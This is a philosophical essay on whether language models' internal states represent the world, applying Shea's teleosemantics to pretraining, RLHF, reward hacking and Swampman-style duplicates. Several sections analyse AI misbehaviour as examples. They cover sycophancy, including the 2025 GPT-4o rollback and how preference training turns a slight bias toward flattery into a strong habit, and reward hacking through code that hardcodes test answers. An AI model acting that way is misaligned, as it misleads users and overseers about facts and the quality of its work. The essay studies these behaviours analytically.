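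*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether sequence models generalised to new tasks as if they had learned a particular world model. Many predicted the next token very well but showed only a limited tendency to generalise in this way. They may have relied on coarser states, such as ones that group situations by which tokens can follow. Two Othello boards can differ in one corner and still allow the same moves, and a network whose only task is to predict the next move need not distinguish them at that point in the game. A failure to generalise to new tasks therefore counts against giving a model's states richer content than the original task required, but it does not show that they had no content in that task.

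### The argument that pretraining can reach beyond text

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, substantially revised for final publication in 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière use the Othello network to argue that pretraining can sometimes produce states that are about things outside language. The paper's targets include a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. The octopus learns to imitate their messages without ever having seen the things they mention, such as coconuts, and intuitively its own messages mean nothing.

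Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something. It must carry information about that thing, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models easily meet the first condition, because the models learn from text by people who interact with the world they write about. The models' link to the world is indirect, but most people who talk about enriched uranium have had no direct contact with it either.

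The function condition is harder. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the *proximate* function of a language model is to predict tokens, but argue that it may also have *ultimate* functions, such as describing real situations accurately, that it fulfils by predicting tokens. Their argument is based on efficiency. There are many more ways to describe situations than there are situations. If a domain has 1,000 possible situations, each of which people might describe in 10,000 ways, a network could memorise ten million descriptions, or it could track which situation is the actual one and predict from that. Tracking the situation takes far fewer parameters, so training should favour it when the data are varied enough. The states that track the situation then acquire the function of carrying information about it, which in the Othello network is information about the board.

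Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict this conclusion to limited domains, because ordinary text lacks the fixed pieces and strict rules of a game. In a 2026 post about the paper, they call this the more tentative of their two arguments and say it is most plausible in formally constrained domains.

They also appeal to a pretrained model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as pairing colour words with numerical colour coordinates. On one account, the model is then optimising for a goal that concerns colours. But the examples do not change the model's weights, and the model gets no feedback on whether its own answers were right. It is hard to find a stabilizing process other than the pretraining that produced the general ability.

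The argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* draws more on teleosemantics in general than on Shea. The abstract of the final version attributes both conditions to teleosemantic theories, and the paper cites Shea alongside Millikan and Neander as theorists who build on selected functions. It does not rely on Shea's definitions of task functions or UE information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière assign functions to internal states, whereas Shea begins with what the whole system achieves. In pretraining, an accurate description of a situation contributes nothing to learning unless it also matches the next token. The ultimate functions that Coelho Mollo and Millière propose would therefore be hard to count as stabilized functions in Shea's sense. On Shea's theory, a state could still represent the board because the board explains how the network predicts, but only if the network's task concerns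 something distal.

The board position is arguably distal, as evening is for the flower. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, so a network that treats those orders alike has several routes to one condition. The position also helps to explain why the network's predictions succeed, since it determined which moves the program could make.

Yet given the rules, the list of moves fixes the state of every square. The network tracks a complicated function of its input, not a further fact that the input could be wrong about. If a player at a championship forgot to turn over a disc and nobody noticed, a network that had learned the rules would track the position implied by the moves, not the disc on the table. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks that learn several versions of the rules, under which the same moves can leave a square in different states. What a network tracks thus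 depends on the rules behind its training games, but it is still a position in an abstract game. Shea's worked examples involve places, objects and quantities in an organism's surroundings, and his theory does not clearly settle whether an abstract position counts as distal.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, has the right functions, because its training does not obviously favour states that track more of the world than the matching requires. This doubt also raises a difficulty for their own argument, since pretraining on text likewise favours only what prediction requires. If tracking a hidden situation can become a function because it is efficient, the same should hold for CLIP, since there are far more possible pictures of dogs than kinds of dog.

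### Word vectors and what makes them work

Word vectors show more clearly what happens when a sequence does not determine the facts behind it. Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each word. A talk abstract from Umeå University proposes starting with Word2Vec when applying teleosemantics to language models, because Word2Vec has no attention heads or later stages of training.

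In one common version, the network learns to tell words that really occurred near each other from random pairs. Each word *w* has a vector *v*, and each possible neighbour *c* has a vector *u*. The network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results to get *u*·*v*, and estimates the probability that the pair is genuine as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*·*v*)).

The estimate is about 0.88 if *u*·*v* is 2 and about 0.12 if it is −2. Training raises the estimate for genuine pairs and lowers it for random ones. Because "tea" and "coffee" both occur near "cup", "drink" and "hot", their vectors must both have high dot products with the vectors for those neighbours, so the two vectors tend to end up close together. This fits an old idea in linguistics, that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts it occurs in, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe of language models in general.

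Tea and coffee are also both hot drinks, which is largely why people write about them in similar ways. An explanation of the network's success that starts from the drinks has to include this fact about writers, whereas one that starts from the contexts in which the words appear does not. So by Shea's standard, the correlation with the drinks explains the network's success only indirectly.

His test of strengthening and weakening a correlation gives the same result. Suppose nearly everyone in the training text writes about tomatoes as vegetables, though botanically they are fruit. Moving the vector for "tomato" towards those for fruit would bring it closer to the botanical facts and make the network worse at its task. Moving it closer to the way people use the word would make the network better. If the vectors represent anything, it is patterns of word use. (The distances between vectors may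 also match relations in the world, but a structural correspondence would have to pass a similar test.)

In Othello, this test cannot separate the two candidates, the position and a pattern in the moves. The moves fix the position, so a state that tracks one more closely also tracks the other more closely, and either description explains the improved predictions. Othello is the best case for Coelho Mollo and Millière because its rules are strict, so the network does well by tracking the position exactly. For the same reason, the game cannot show that pretraining favours tracking the world where it diverges from the text.

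Such cases do occur in the pretraining of large language models. Suppose a passage full of factual mistakes ends with "The capital of Australia is". The model may lower its error by giving "Sydney" a higher probability than it would in an encyclopedia article. A state that tracked what this writer believed would help more than one that tracked only which city is the capital. Writers' beliefs lie outside the text, and many cues reveal them, so they might be a better candidate for distal content than the facts they write about. The facts would still matter, since most writers know most of what they write about, but only through what writers put on the page. Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main case on preference training, in which people can reward an answer for being true.

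## Chatbots after training on feedback: functions that concern the world

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if writing an exam paper. Developers train it further to turn it into a chatbot. In instruction tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses to instructions. In preference training, it learns from judgements about which answers are better. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the usual standards are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which includes factual accuracy. They argue that training a model to meet such standards can make its internal states be about the world.

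### From a judgement to a change in the weights

The best-known method of preference training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which has four steps:

1. The model generates several answers to each prompt.
2. People rank the answers according to the developers' standards.
3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from the rankings to give any answer a score.
4. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to the language model's weights makes high-scoring answers more probable.

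Developers usually fit the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))), which uses the same logistic function that Word2Vec applies to pairs of words.

Suppose the model names "Canberra" as the capital of Australia 40% of the time and "Sydney" 60% of the time, and that these answers earn rewards of 1 and 0. We can write the probability of "Canberra" as 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so *z* starts at about −0.41. In a simple version of the method, the model must first give an answer, sampled from these probabilities. The method then subtracts the average reward, 0.4, from the reward for that answer and multiplies the difference by the slope of the logarithm of the answer's probability with respect to *z*. If the model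 says "Canberra", *z* changes by (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.36, and the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 49%. If it says "Sydney", *z* changes by (0 − 0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.16, and the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 44%.

Preference training fits Shea's learning clause better than pretraining does, because what follows from an answer affects whether the model gives similar answers later. In pretraining, the next token is the same whatever the network predicts. Shea also distinguishes learning through feedback from imitation. If someone picks up a habit simply by watching others, feedback has not stabilized it. Instruction tuning is closer to imitation, since it scores how well the model matches the examples rather than what its own responses achieve.

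Coelho Mollo and Millière's example uses a different method, *direct preference optimization*. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair and lowers that of the other, without a separate reward model. If the model wrote both answers, this still reinforces its own behaviour. But if other models or people wrote them, training may raise the probability of an answer that the model has never given, which fits Shea's clause less well.

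### The argument from factual accuracy

In the simplest case, which is imaginary, judges rank answers only by how true they are, so training makes true answers more probable. Internal states that carry information about the world help the model give true answers, so training keeps those states because of the information they carry. On a teleosemantic view, this gives them the function of carrying that information. A state whose function is to track which city is Australia's capital can fail to do so, which makes error possible.

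Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model does not have to be very accurate to have such states. It can sometimes make things up, as long as training selected the states for tracking the facts. They think the standards of helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world, since advice has to work to be helpful and an answer is harmful if it could cause real damage.

None of this requires a camera or a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière challenge the intuition that it does by imagining a brain implant that records everything its owner perceives and does. A network trained on millions of these recordings could learn to predict the next few seconds of each. It would have learned from sight, sound and movement, but would still only be predicting the next item in a record. A robot body that only carries out a language model's commands adds no new content either. Coelho Mollo and Millière write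 in their 2026 post that what matters is whether selection favoured the system's states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour.

Shea begins with what the whole model achieves, so the corresponding claim is that giving true answers is one of the model's task functions. A good chatbot probably meets the robustness requirement, since it can state the same fact in response to many different questions and in several languages. It is harder to say whether training stabilized the giving of true answers or another outcome that usually accompanies it.

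### Truth, approval or a score

Several steps connect a fact to the chatbot's weights. A well-informed rater knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so she prefers the answer "Canberra". Training on her preference leads the reward model to score that answer highly, and the high score changes the chatbot's weights. The stabilized outcome could therefore be telling the truth, winning approval or getting a high score.

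Shea's idea that an outcome must contribute directly suggests a way to choose between telling the truth and winning approval as the model's function. His learning clause does not include the word "directly", but he applies the idea to the macaque that reaches for a grape. Telling the truth seems more like moving the arm than getting the grape, because it affects the model's behaviour only by winning approval. The example of the child who claps for a parent's smile suggests the same conclusion.

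Approval, or more exactly giving answers of a kind that raters prefer, looks like the best candidate for the function. The score could be preferred because it is even closer to the change in the weights, and in the last step of training no person needs to read the answers. But something in the macaque's brain also has to register the grape before its habits change, and Shea does not conclude that the macaque's function is to set off that signal.

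Even if a model's task is to please raters, its states could represent which city is the capital, if that explains how it pleases them. Similarly, the robot's task is to reach its charger, but *r* represents the robot's position.

Whether a model trained on feedback represents the facts or raters' opinions depends partly on the mistakes raters make. Suppose they reject the true answer 10% of the time. If these are random slips, the model can't predict them from the question, so it does best by telling the truth, which wins approval 90% of the time. If raters instead share misconceptions about 10% of questions, a model that tracks the facts still wins approval 90% of the time, but one that tracks raters' opinions wins it every time. By Shea's test of strengthening a correlation, shared mistakes therefore favour opinions as the content.

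Animal experiments have the same structure. If a macaque gets juice for reporting which way a cloud of dots is moving, we would normally say that its states represent the motion and not the experimenter's view of it. But if the apparatus rewarded the wrong answer whenever the dots moved slowly, the macaque would learn to answer wrongly in those cases.

Whether the model represents the fact also depends on how it computes its answer. An explanation that starts from the facts has to add that raters know them, which makes the role of the facts look mediated in Shea's sense. But the model might contain this link itself, if it first determines which city is the capital and then, in a separate step, works out what raters would like to hear. The earlier state could then represent the fact, much as ALCOVE's hidden node represents an object even though correct sorting depends on the object's category.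 The case for saying that a model represents the fact would be weaker if it had no separate steps. We would need probes and interventions to find out whether a particular model has them.

In practice, training can lead a chatbot to match users' opinions instead of the facts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within four days because the model agreed with users even when they were obviously wrong. The company confirmed that its training had accidentally caused this.

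Preference training can turn a slight bias into a strong habit. Developers usually add a penalty, whose strength we can call β, to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. Training then pushes the probability of each answer *a* towards a value proportional to

π₀(*a*) e^(*r*(*a*)/β),

where π₀(*a*) is its earlier probability and *r*(*a*) its reward. If 55% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, the rewards differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.05 and both answers equally likely beforehand, the flattering answer ends up with a probability of about 98%.

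Shea also requires stabilization to be systematic. Truth meets this condition where developers tell raters to reward accuracy and the raters can judge it, because raters then prefer true answers for the same reason each time. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where training emphasised accuracy. On an obscure subject, raters may have to go by how confident an answer sounds, and would then prefer a true answer only by chance.

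In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage like this should make the difference between having content and lacking it. Pretraining accounts for most of what makes language models impressive. GPT-3, for example, outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks without any fine-tuning.

This is less odd on Shea's theory. An animal can learn that two things go together before it uses the association for anything. Shea thinks the association's function is then very indefinite, something like tracking whatever useful thing goes with the pattern. Once the association guides behaviour that feedback stabilizes, its function can become much more specific. Pretraining could likewise supply the associations, and feedback could make their functions specific while adding little to what the model can do. According to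 Coelho Mollo and Millière, fine-tuning has also become increasingly central to models' capabilities since 2024.

### Answers that a program can check

In some training, a program determines the reward, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the model's final answer with a stored one. For a coding problem, it can run *unit tests*, which check whether the code gives the right results for particular inputs.

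This does not remove the gap between what developers want and what they reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes passing unit tests as a proxy for working code, just as user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation. Models learn to exploit such gaps, which is called *reward hacking*. Suppose a model must write code to add the numbers in a list, and the tests check that [1, 2, 3] gives 6 and [10, 5] gives 15. Code that adds will pass, but so will code that recognizes these two lists and returns stored totals. Both programs earn the same reward, so the outcome that training directly stabilizes is passing the tests.

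Robustness helps to narrow the gap between passing the tests and writing code that works. The stored totals work for only two lists, while code that adds works for any list. If the tests are hidden and varied, almost the only way to pass them consistently is to write working code. But a weakness that all the tests share has the same effect as a misconception that all raters share. If no test includes an empty list, training cannot favour code that handles one.

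A model might also represent the grading itself. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that pushing a model's activations towards "automated grading" made its behaviour less aligned with what people want. On 100 coding tasks, however, the results of pushing towards it and away from it did not differ significantly. So if the model has a state that represents automated grading, it does not seem to explain how the model solves those tasks, though it might explain some of its other behaviour.

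Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers does little to show that a model represents things in its surroundings, because numbers are as abstract as positions in Othello. Training with tools is more promising. Suppose a model has to repair a program by opening files, editing them and running the result. Its edits change the files, which affect what it reads next. The model can try another edit if the first produces an error message, and if a component is missing, it can install it or do without it. The model reaches a working program from different starting points and by different routes, as the robot reaches its charger.

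By Shea's definitions, this is a better case than training on ratings. The outcome is robust and lies outside the model, and the reward depends on what is in the files, regardless of what anyone believes about them. A state that tracks which file contains the bug can also explain failure, since the model will edit the wrong code if that state is wrong. Making the state more accurate would improve the results, and there is no rater whose opinion it might represent instead. The tests are still a proxy, but a model that mislocates the bug will usually fail them too.

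Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about recent models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn from images, language, and records of bodily position and movement. They say that training stabilizes some of the models' states because those states help to choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world. On Shea's theory, the stabilized outcome depends on what is scored in training. It is copying if the score measures how closely a robot arm copies recorded movements, but picking up a cup if the score measures whether the arm has done that.

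It is also unclear which part of a tool-using system has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest several candidates, including the language model, a planning component and the whole loop of model and tools. On Shea's theory, if training rewarded what the model and its tools achieved together, the task could belong to the two combined, even if all the relevant vehicles are in the model.

### When the stages disagree

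A chatbot may go through all these kinds of training in turn, and each can stabilize a different outcome in the same weights. As in Shea's rats, the resulting functions can conflict. Suppose a user insists that a bug is in file A when it is in file B. Ratings may have reinforced agreeing with users, while tests reinforced finding bugs. If the model edits file A, its state for the bug's location may be wrong, or that state may be correct but have less influence on the edit than a state that tracks the user's opinion. In the second case, the model represents the bug's location correctly but still fails to repair the program. Researchers could distinguish these cases by probing for both states and intervening on each.

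The penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour preserves some of what pretraining stabilized. In the formula above, the final odds of an answer are its earlier odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. If "Canberra" starts at 40% and has a reward 1 higher than "Sydney", it ends at about 64% when β is 1 and at about 99% when β is 0.2.

On Shea's theory, a system can keep a function it can no longer perform, so a chatbot might still have the function of predicting text even where feedback has made it worse at this. If it writes "Canberra" at the end of a passage whose author would have put "Sydney", it fails to predict the text but states the fact correctly. Whether the model got it right therefore depends, on this theory, on which function is being assessed.

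We could avoid choosing among these histories by looking at what people use the model for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system has a *deployment function* to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is then whatever it does that helps the system do this, even if the engineers do not know how the component works. Roman concrete lasted in seawater because minerals in it formed plates that resist fractures. On this view, forming the plates was the minerals' function, although no Roman knew about the plates. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training rewarded something else.

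The proposal suits researchers who want a model to work well in its present use. But deployment functions, like Shea's design functions, give a system only derived content, so they do not help show that a chatbot's states are about the world independently of what people intend. They may also explain less about how a fault arose. Suppose a chatbot deployed to give factual answers has a state that tracks raters' opinions. Its deployment function implies that the state malfunctions when those opinions are wrong, but we need the training history to explain why the state tracks them.

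### Contact with the world at second hand

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2023) questions whether raters can pass on their own contact with the world, even if they reward true answers. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the paper cites work from 2026.) A frog goes hungry when its fly detectors misfire, so their mistakes have consequences in the same world they respond to. A rater, by contrast, compares a piece of text with her own beliefs, and the model receives her verdict as a number. Cojocariu concludes that training selects for linguistic adequacy, and that the model's connection to the world is only derived from the rater's.

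This is partly right on Shea's terms. The model receives the rater's verdict on a text, so approval is a better candidate than truth for the stabilized outcome. But Shea does not require the learner's survival to depend on that outcome, and the earlier example of the macaque and its juice shows that a function can belong to the learner even if someone else sets the standard.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers soon use the word "outside" differently, because going outside now means entering a lethal vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself.

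A teleosemantic theory can explain the case as an error. The model's advice is wrong on Mars in the way that a honeybee's dance is false after a farmer has mown the flowers. The model's failure to adjust does not show that it lacks content, because a state can represent something without changing whenever that thing does. A chickadee's memory of its hidden food does not change when another bird steals the food, but the memory is still about where the food is.

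The objection is weaker against training with tools, since broken code fails its tests whatever anyone thinks of it. Cojocariu could reply that files and error messages still reach the model as text. But everything a brain learns about the world reaches it as nerve impulses, and some of its states are about other things. Cojocariu also disagrees more fundamentally with this approach, because he thinks organisms achieve grounding through experience, as when a cat tracks a mouse, whereas Shea's account concerns content that does not depend on consciousness.

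Harnad, who posed the original problem of how the symbols in a computer could get their meaning, sets a different requirement in *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He accepts that people learn most words through other words, but argues that they must first connect enough words directly to things they can recognise and handle. He puts the minimum at about 1,000 words, from which definitions could supply the rest of a dictionary. A blind person can learn about colour from others because she relates what they tell her to her own experiences, but a chatbot trained only on text has no experiences to relate it to.

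Harnad asks what words mean *to* a system, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything. On Shea's theory, an ability to recognise apples would matter if it helped explain how a system performs its tasks, but having states about apples does not generally require that ability.

### Meaning from an existing language

A chatbot's sentences might mean something even if its internal states represent nothing. Grindrod argues that the sentences get their meaning from the language they belong to. One version of the argument adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's view that names belong to shared practices. In these practices, *producers* deal directly with the thing named and keep the information about it up to date, and *consumers* pick up the name and the information from them. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod thinks that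 language models can be consumers too. He drops Evans's further condition that speakers must intend to take part in the practice.

Grindrod reaches the same conclusion from Millikan's account of language. On her view, people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and this history gives the word its meaning. If an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, that history doesn't help explain the marks. A language model produces a word because of how people have used it, so the model's output continues that history.

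*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues the opposite. The same expression can express different concepts on different occasions. Which one it expresses depends on the speaker's intentions, and language models lack the necessary intentions. Grindrod points to a proposal that later text can determine which concept was expressed. On this proposal, if a chatbot mentions a bank and goes on to discuss interest rates, it was referring to a financial institution.

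Grindrod's account leaves open whether a chatbot's internal states represent the world. A program that printed random sentences from an encyclopedia would produce meaningful and mostly true sentences without representing anything they describe. Likewise, a chatbot's true answer about Canberra does not by itself show that any of its activations represent the city.

But the account matters to the argument from preference training. Raters can reward an answer for being true only if it already has a meaning, and it has one because they read it as English. The outputs therefore need meaning before this kind of feedback can give meaning to the internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière reverse this order of explanation, saying that outputs refer to the world because internal states with content helped to produce them.

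The argument is not circular, because the meaning that raters rely on comes from human speakers. Shea allows money to reinforce a habit, though money, too, has value only because people accept it. But if the argument works, the contents of a chatbot's states depend partly on how people understood its words during training. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models' contents depend on people, but maintain that the models' states can have those contents when nobody is interpreting them.

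## Chance duplicates, copied weights and new tasks: how much history is needed

Most or all of a chatbot's training is over by the time anyone talks to it. On Shea's theory, that training still helps to determine what the chatbot's activations are about. Yet a network with the same weights would give the same answers whatever its history, so one can ask why history should matter. Philosophers usually raise this question with Davidson's Swampman, a duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident.

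In the original story, Swampman replaces Davidson, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that the replica would mean nothing by its words, and that it could not recognise his friends because it had never met them. Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), quotes this beside a similar case of her own from 1984, in which she had also denied that the double has thoughts. Davidson's reason was that the replica lacked a personal past, while Millikan's was that her double lacked an evolutionary one. Critics of historical theories argued instead that the replica would talk and plan as well as anyone, so its states must have content, and content can't depend on history.

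The thought experiment does not depend on lightning. *Functions and mental representation* presents a method, based on current genetic engineering, for producing human-like individuals who are not products of natural selection in the sense these theories require. Comparable cases are even easier to produce with networks, since anyone can copy a list of weights or draw one at random.

### Catcher and Misser

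Shea begins with a simpler duplicate, a robot like the one that returns to its charger, but assembled by chance when an earthquake strikes an engineer's workshop. From the start, it travels to position 10 from anywhere on the bench. Then a random event changes *t*, and it travels to 13 instead. The robot has either gone wrong or successfully reached a new destination, and Shea holds that there is so far no basis for choosing between these descriptions. But if the robot had already learned to go to 10 by recharging there, going to 13 would be a failure.

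He repeats the argument with two chance-made systems that reach for moving objects. Catcher catches them. Misser reaches slightly too far to the outside, so each object glances off the edge of its hand and carries on. Misser's behaviour is just as robust as Catcher's, because it produces the same result from many starting positions and adjusts if something disturbs the object's path. If robustness were enough to give a system a task, Misser's task would be to make objects glance off its hand, and the occasional catch would be a failure.

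Suppose that a chance change in Catcher's circuits makes it behave like Misser, so that its hand arrives 5 centimetres to one side of each object. We could say that one of its internal states misrepresents the object's path by 5 centimetres and spoils the catch, or that the state is correct and Catcher now succeeds at grazing things. A theory that relies only on present robust outcomes always implies the second description, so it can't count any system as reliably wrong. On such a theory, a duplicate person with a robust habit of eating poisonous berries would succeed each time. If Catcher had first spent a while catching things, with feedback adjusting its reach, that history would be a reason to prefer the first description.

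Shea admits that intuitions about such cases do not prove much, since someone could define success as whatever a system robustly produces. He relies instead on the natural cluster described earlier. In ordinary animals, a mechanism explains how an outcome comes about and a stabilizing process explains why. A new duplicate has the mechanism but has not undergone such a process. This is a reason to think that defining success by robustness alone would be coherent but less useful.

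### How soon content arrives

Shea accepts that a duplicate has no content at the moment of creation, at least of the subpersonal kind he is concerned with. He leaves open that a duplicate human might have conscious states or thoughts with content straight away. The duplicate begins to acquire subpersonal content, one behaviour at a time, once feedback affects what it does. Shea compares this with memory and friendship. Swampman would start with only apparent memories, but he would soon have real memories of the swamp, and in time real friends. A theory that recognised only evolutionary functions would deny him content even after a long life of learning.

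The first catch comes before any feedback, so the state that guided it had no content. We therefore cannot explain the catch by saying that the state was correct. But feedback from that catch can still strengthen the behaviour, because learning in Shea's sense does not require the learner to represent anything.

A duplicate that performs well from the start raises a further problem, which Shea does not discuss. When the single unit that learned to put an object in box A had an output of 0.5, one step of gradient descent changed its weight by 0.5. If chance had given it a weight that produced an output of 0.99, the same step would have changed the weight by only 0.01. If feedback can stabilize a behaviour only by improving it, a duplicate that starts out better gains a task function more slowly. Shea could reply that feedback also stabilizes a behaviour by maintaining it, since even good weights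 need correction whenever the network learns something else.

### Millikan's and Papineau's replies

Millikan argues that no *real kind* includes both us and Swampman, Davidson's exact replica. The members of a real kind resemble one another for a good reason, so we can learn about some of them by studying others. Humans form a real kind because their genes descend from a common pool and similar selection pressures keep the species stable. Davidson and Swampman also form one, because their inner structure is identical. If humans generally salivate at food, then Davidson probably does, and so does Swampman, but on her view this inference relies on logic and not on any empirical connection between Swampman and humanity. She adds that Swampman would be neither tall nor short for his kind, because he has no kind to compare him with, and that none of his organs could work properly or improperly.

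Shea thinks this leaves out the important step. Humans are also physical objects, and the law of gravity would apply to Swampman if he fell off a cliff. Millikan needs to explain why generalizations about content apply to the species and not to the wider category of physical things, especially since we could predict Swampman's behaviour by treating him as if he had beliefs. Shea's own explanation is that content-based generalizations work as well as they do because of the cluster, and new duplicates fall outside it.

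Papineau's reply, in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), compares representation with water. Something that looked and tasted like water but was not H₂O would not be water. Likewise, Swampman could pass every everyday test for having representations and still lack what science has found representation to be. Papineau concedes that history adds little to our understanding of how representation works today, but argues that it explains why the features of representational systems occur together. Such systems evolved separately many times, yet they tend to recognise distant conditions through varied stimuli, build up intermediate representations and adjust through conditioning. Similar selection pressures produced the resemblance, as they did among swallows, bats and dragonflies, which all catch insects in flight. He takes that shared cause to be the essence of representation.

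This is close to Shea's cluster but differs in two ways that matter for networks. Papineau's formula mentions only systems that natural selection shaped to help animals suit their behaviour to their circumstances, so taken literally it excludes anything that gradient descent shaped. He also grants that if swamp creatures were common, scientists could not have found selection to be the essence of representation. Commenting on an earlier version of the argument, Shea says Papineau should not concede that explanations in terms of present properties would be equally good. Shea thinks they are worse, because the properties we share with a duplicate are also found, to some degree, in a great many other things.

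### Functions without a past

Catcher and Misser show that robustness needs a supplement, but not that the supplement has to be history. Some philosophers appeal to future effects instead. Paul Griffiths proposes that functions are effects that will contribute to reproduction. He uses the example of small Australian marsupials whose males put so much effort into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of death.

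Shea's general objections apply here too. Almost any outcome would help in some circumstances, and future benefits cannot cause present behaviour. Whether an effect will increase reproduction depends on the environment and on other animals. Without a specified environment there are too many functions, but specifying the one in which the species evolved brings history back. There is also no principled way to choose between counting children, grandchildren or later descendants. Shea can handle the marsupials by appealing to what the same behaviour did for their ancestors.

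Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, offers a more careful version. A heart has the function of pumping blood if, in the nearest possible situations where it pumps, doing so increases the organism's fitness. Swampman's heart has this function from the start, and a heart that has stopped still has it. Ear-wiggling doesn't have the function of killing predators, even though it would increase fitness if it did kill them, because that possibility is too remote. Which possibilities count as near depends on what we are trying to explain, so functions depend partly on our interests. Nanay also objects that historical theories, which base my heart's function on what past hearts did, need to identify which past things were hearts, and the obvious way is by their function, which would be circular. This objection seems less serious for Shea when a function comes from learning, because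 the relevant past belongs to the same individual, though he still has to say which of its past outputs were of the same type.

Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that accounts like Nanay's face a dilemma. If functions depend on an organism's actual circumstances, the organism loses them too easily. For example, an animal in a sheltered breeding programme, where nothing it does affects its fitness, would have no states that guide its actions. If functions depend instead on what would happen in normal conditions, something has to determine which conditions are normal, and the plausible answer is the conditions selection designed the animal for.

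Perhaps the best reply comes from the abstract *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, which notes that neuroscientists attribute representations without explicit reference to evolutionary history. It proposes that functions depend on the forces that shaped the path of selection or learning, rather than on the path itself. On this view, a trait's function is whatever it is under pressure to do now, and the environment determines that pressure at each moment, as electrical charges determine a field. For a network, the error measure takes the place of fitness. This avoids much of Shea's complaint about having too many functions, because a network under pressure to reduce one particular error is not under pressure to do everything that might someday be useful. A chance duplicate under the same pressure would also have functions immediately.

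Shea considers treating stabilization as a set of forces that hold a system in place, and replies that an organism's dispositions are not like forces that operate all the time. The difficulty is clearer in a network that has finished training. Consider the one-weight network again, with *w* at 3, an input of 2 and an output of 6. If the target is 6, the error is zero and nothing pushes the weight. With a target of 8, the squared error is 4 and the slope is 2 × (6 − 8) × 2 = −8, which would push *w* towards 4. Training uses one of these measures to adjust the weight. Once training ends, neither measure changes the weight, and its value doesn't determine which one is relevant. So either the network loses its function when training stops, or the relevant measure is the one used to train it, which is a fact about its past. Hundertmark's dilemma therefore seems to apply to networks too.

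A defender could point out that a company may retrain or withdraw a chatbot that answers badly, and that this pressure already exists in the present. But if that pressure determined the chatbot's functions, they would change whenever the company changed its plans, even if nothing had yet happened to the chatbot.

### The same weights with different pasts

Now take three copies of that network, each with *w* at 4 and an output of 8. The first learned to output 6, and then a fault changed its weight. The second learned to output 8. The third got its weight from a random number generator. They behave identically, but by Shea's standard the first is making an error, the second is succeeding and the third is doing neither. (A single weight is too simple to have representations in his sense, but the same reasoning applies to larger networks.)

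*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* implies a similar verdict, since it also bases functions on training. Any test on the finished networks, including probes and interventions, would give the same results for all three, so we would need the training records to know which outputs were mistakes.

Papineau can treat swamp people as imaginary, but small swamp networks could exist. If a network has ten weights and each must fall in the right tenth of its range, a random draw succeeds about once in ten billion attempts, which a computer could manage. With a million weights, the odds are one in 10^1,000,000. But to find the successful draw, someone has to test the draws and keep the one that works, so the network's origin is no longer pure chance. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, makes a similar suggestion about a cloud of gas whose particles briefly spell "1+1=2". If anything has optimized the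 message, it may be the search through space and time that found it. On Shea's definitions, a network selected this way has not learned anything and has at most a function by design, because someone chose it for a purpose.

### Copied, merged and frozen networks

Copies are much more common than chance duplicates. Suppose a company trains a chatbot and puts its weights on a thousand new machines, none of which took part in the training. Shea does not discuss this case. If the system in his learning clause is a single machine, the new machines have learned nothing and are in Swampman's position. If the system is the model, meaning the weights wherever they run, the training is part of its own history.

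It makes more sense to treat the model as the system. Developers typically train large models on many machines at once, each processing different examples with its own copy of the weights. The resulting changes apply to every copy, so even during training the learner is not a single machine. Millikan remarks that a person tomorrow will be a sort of copy of that person today, so it is not unusual for a system's history to include copying. Papineau observes that copies of *Moby Dick* share their words because they come from one original. Similarly, a copied chatbot names Canberra because that answer earned rewards earlier, which is the sort of explanation a chance duplicate lacks.

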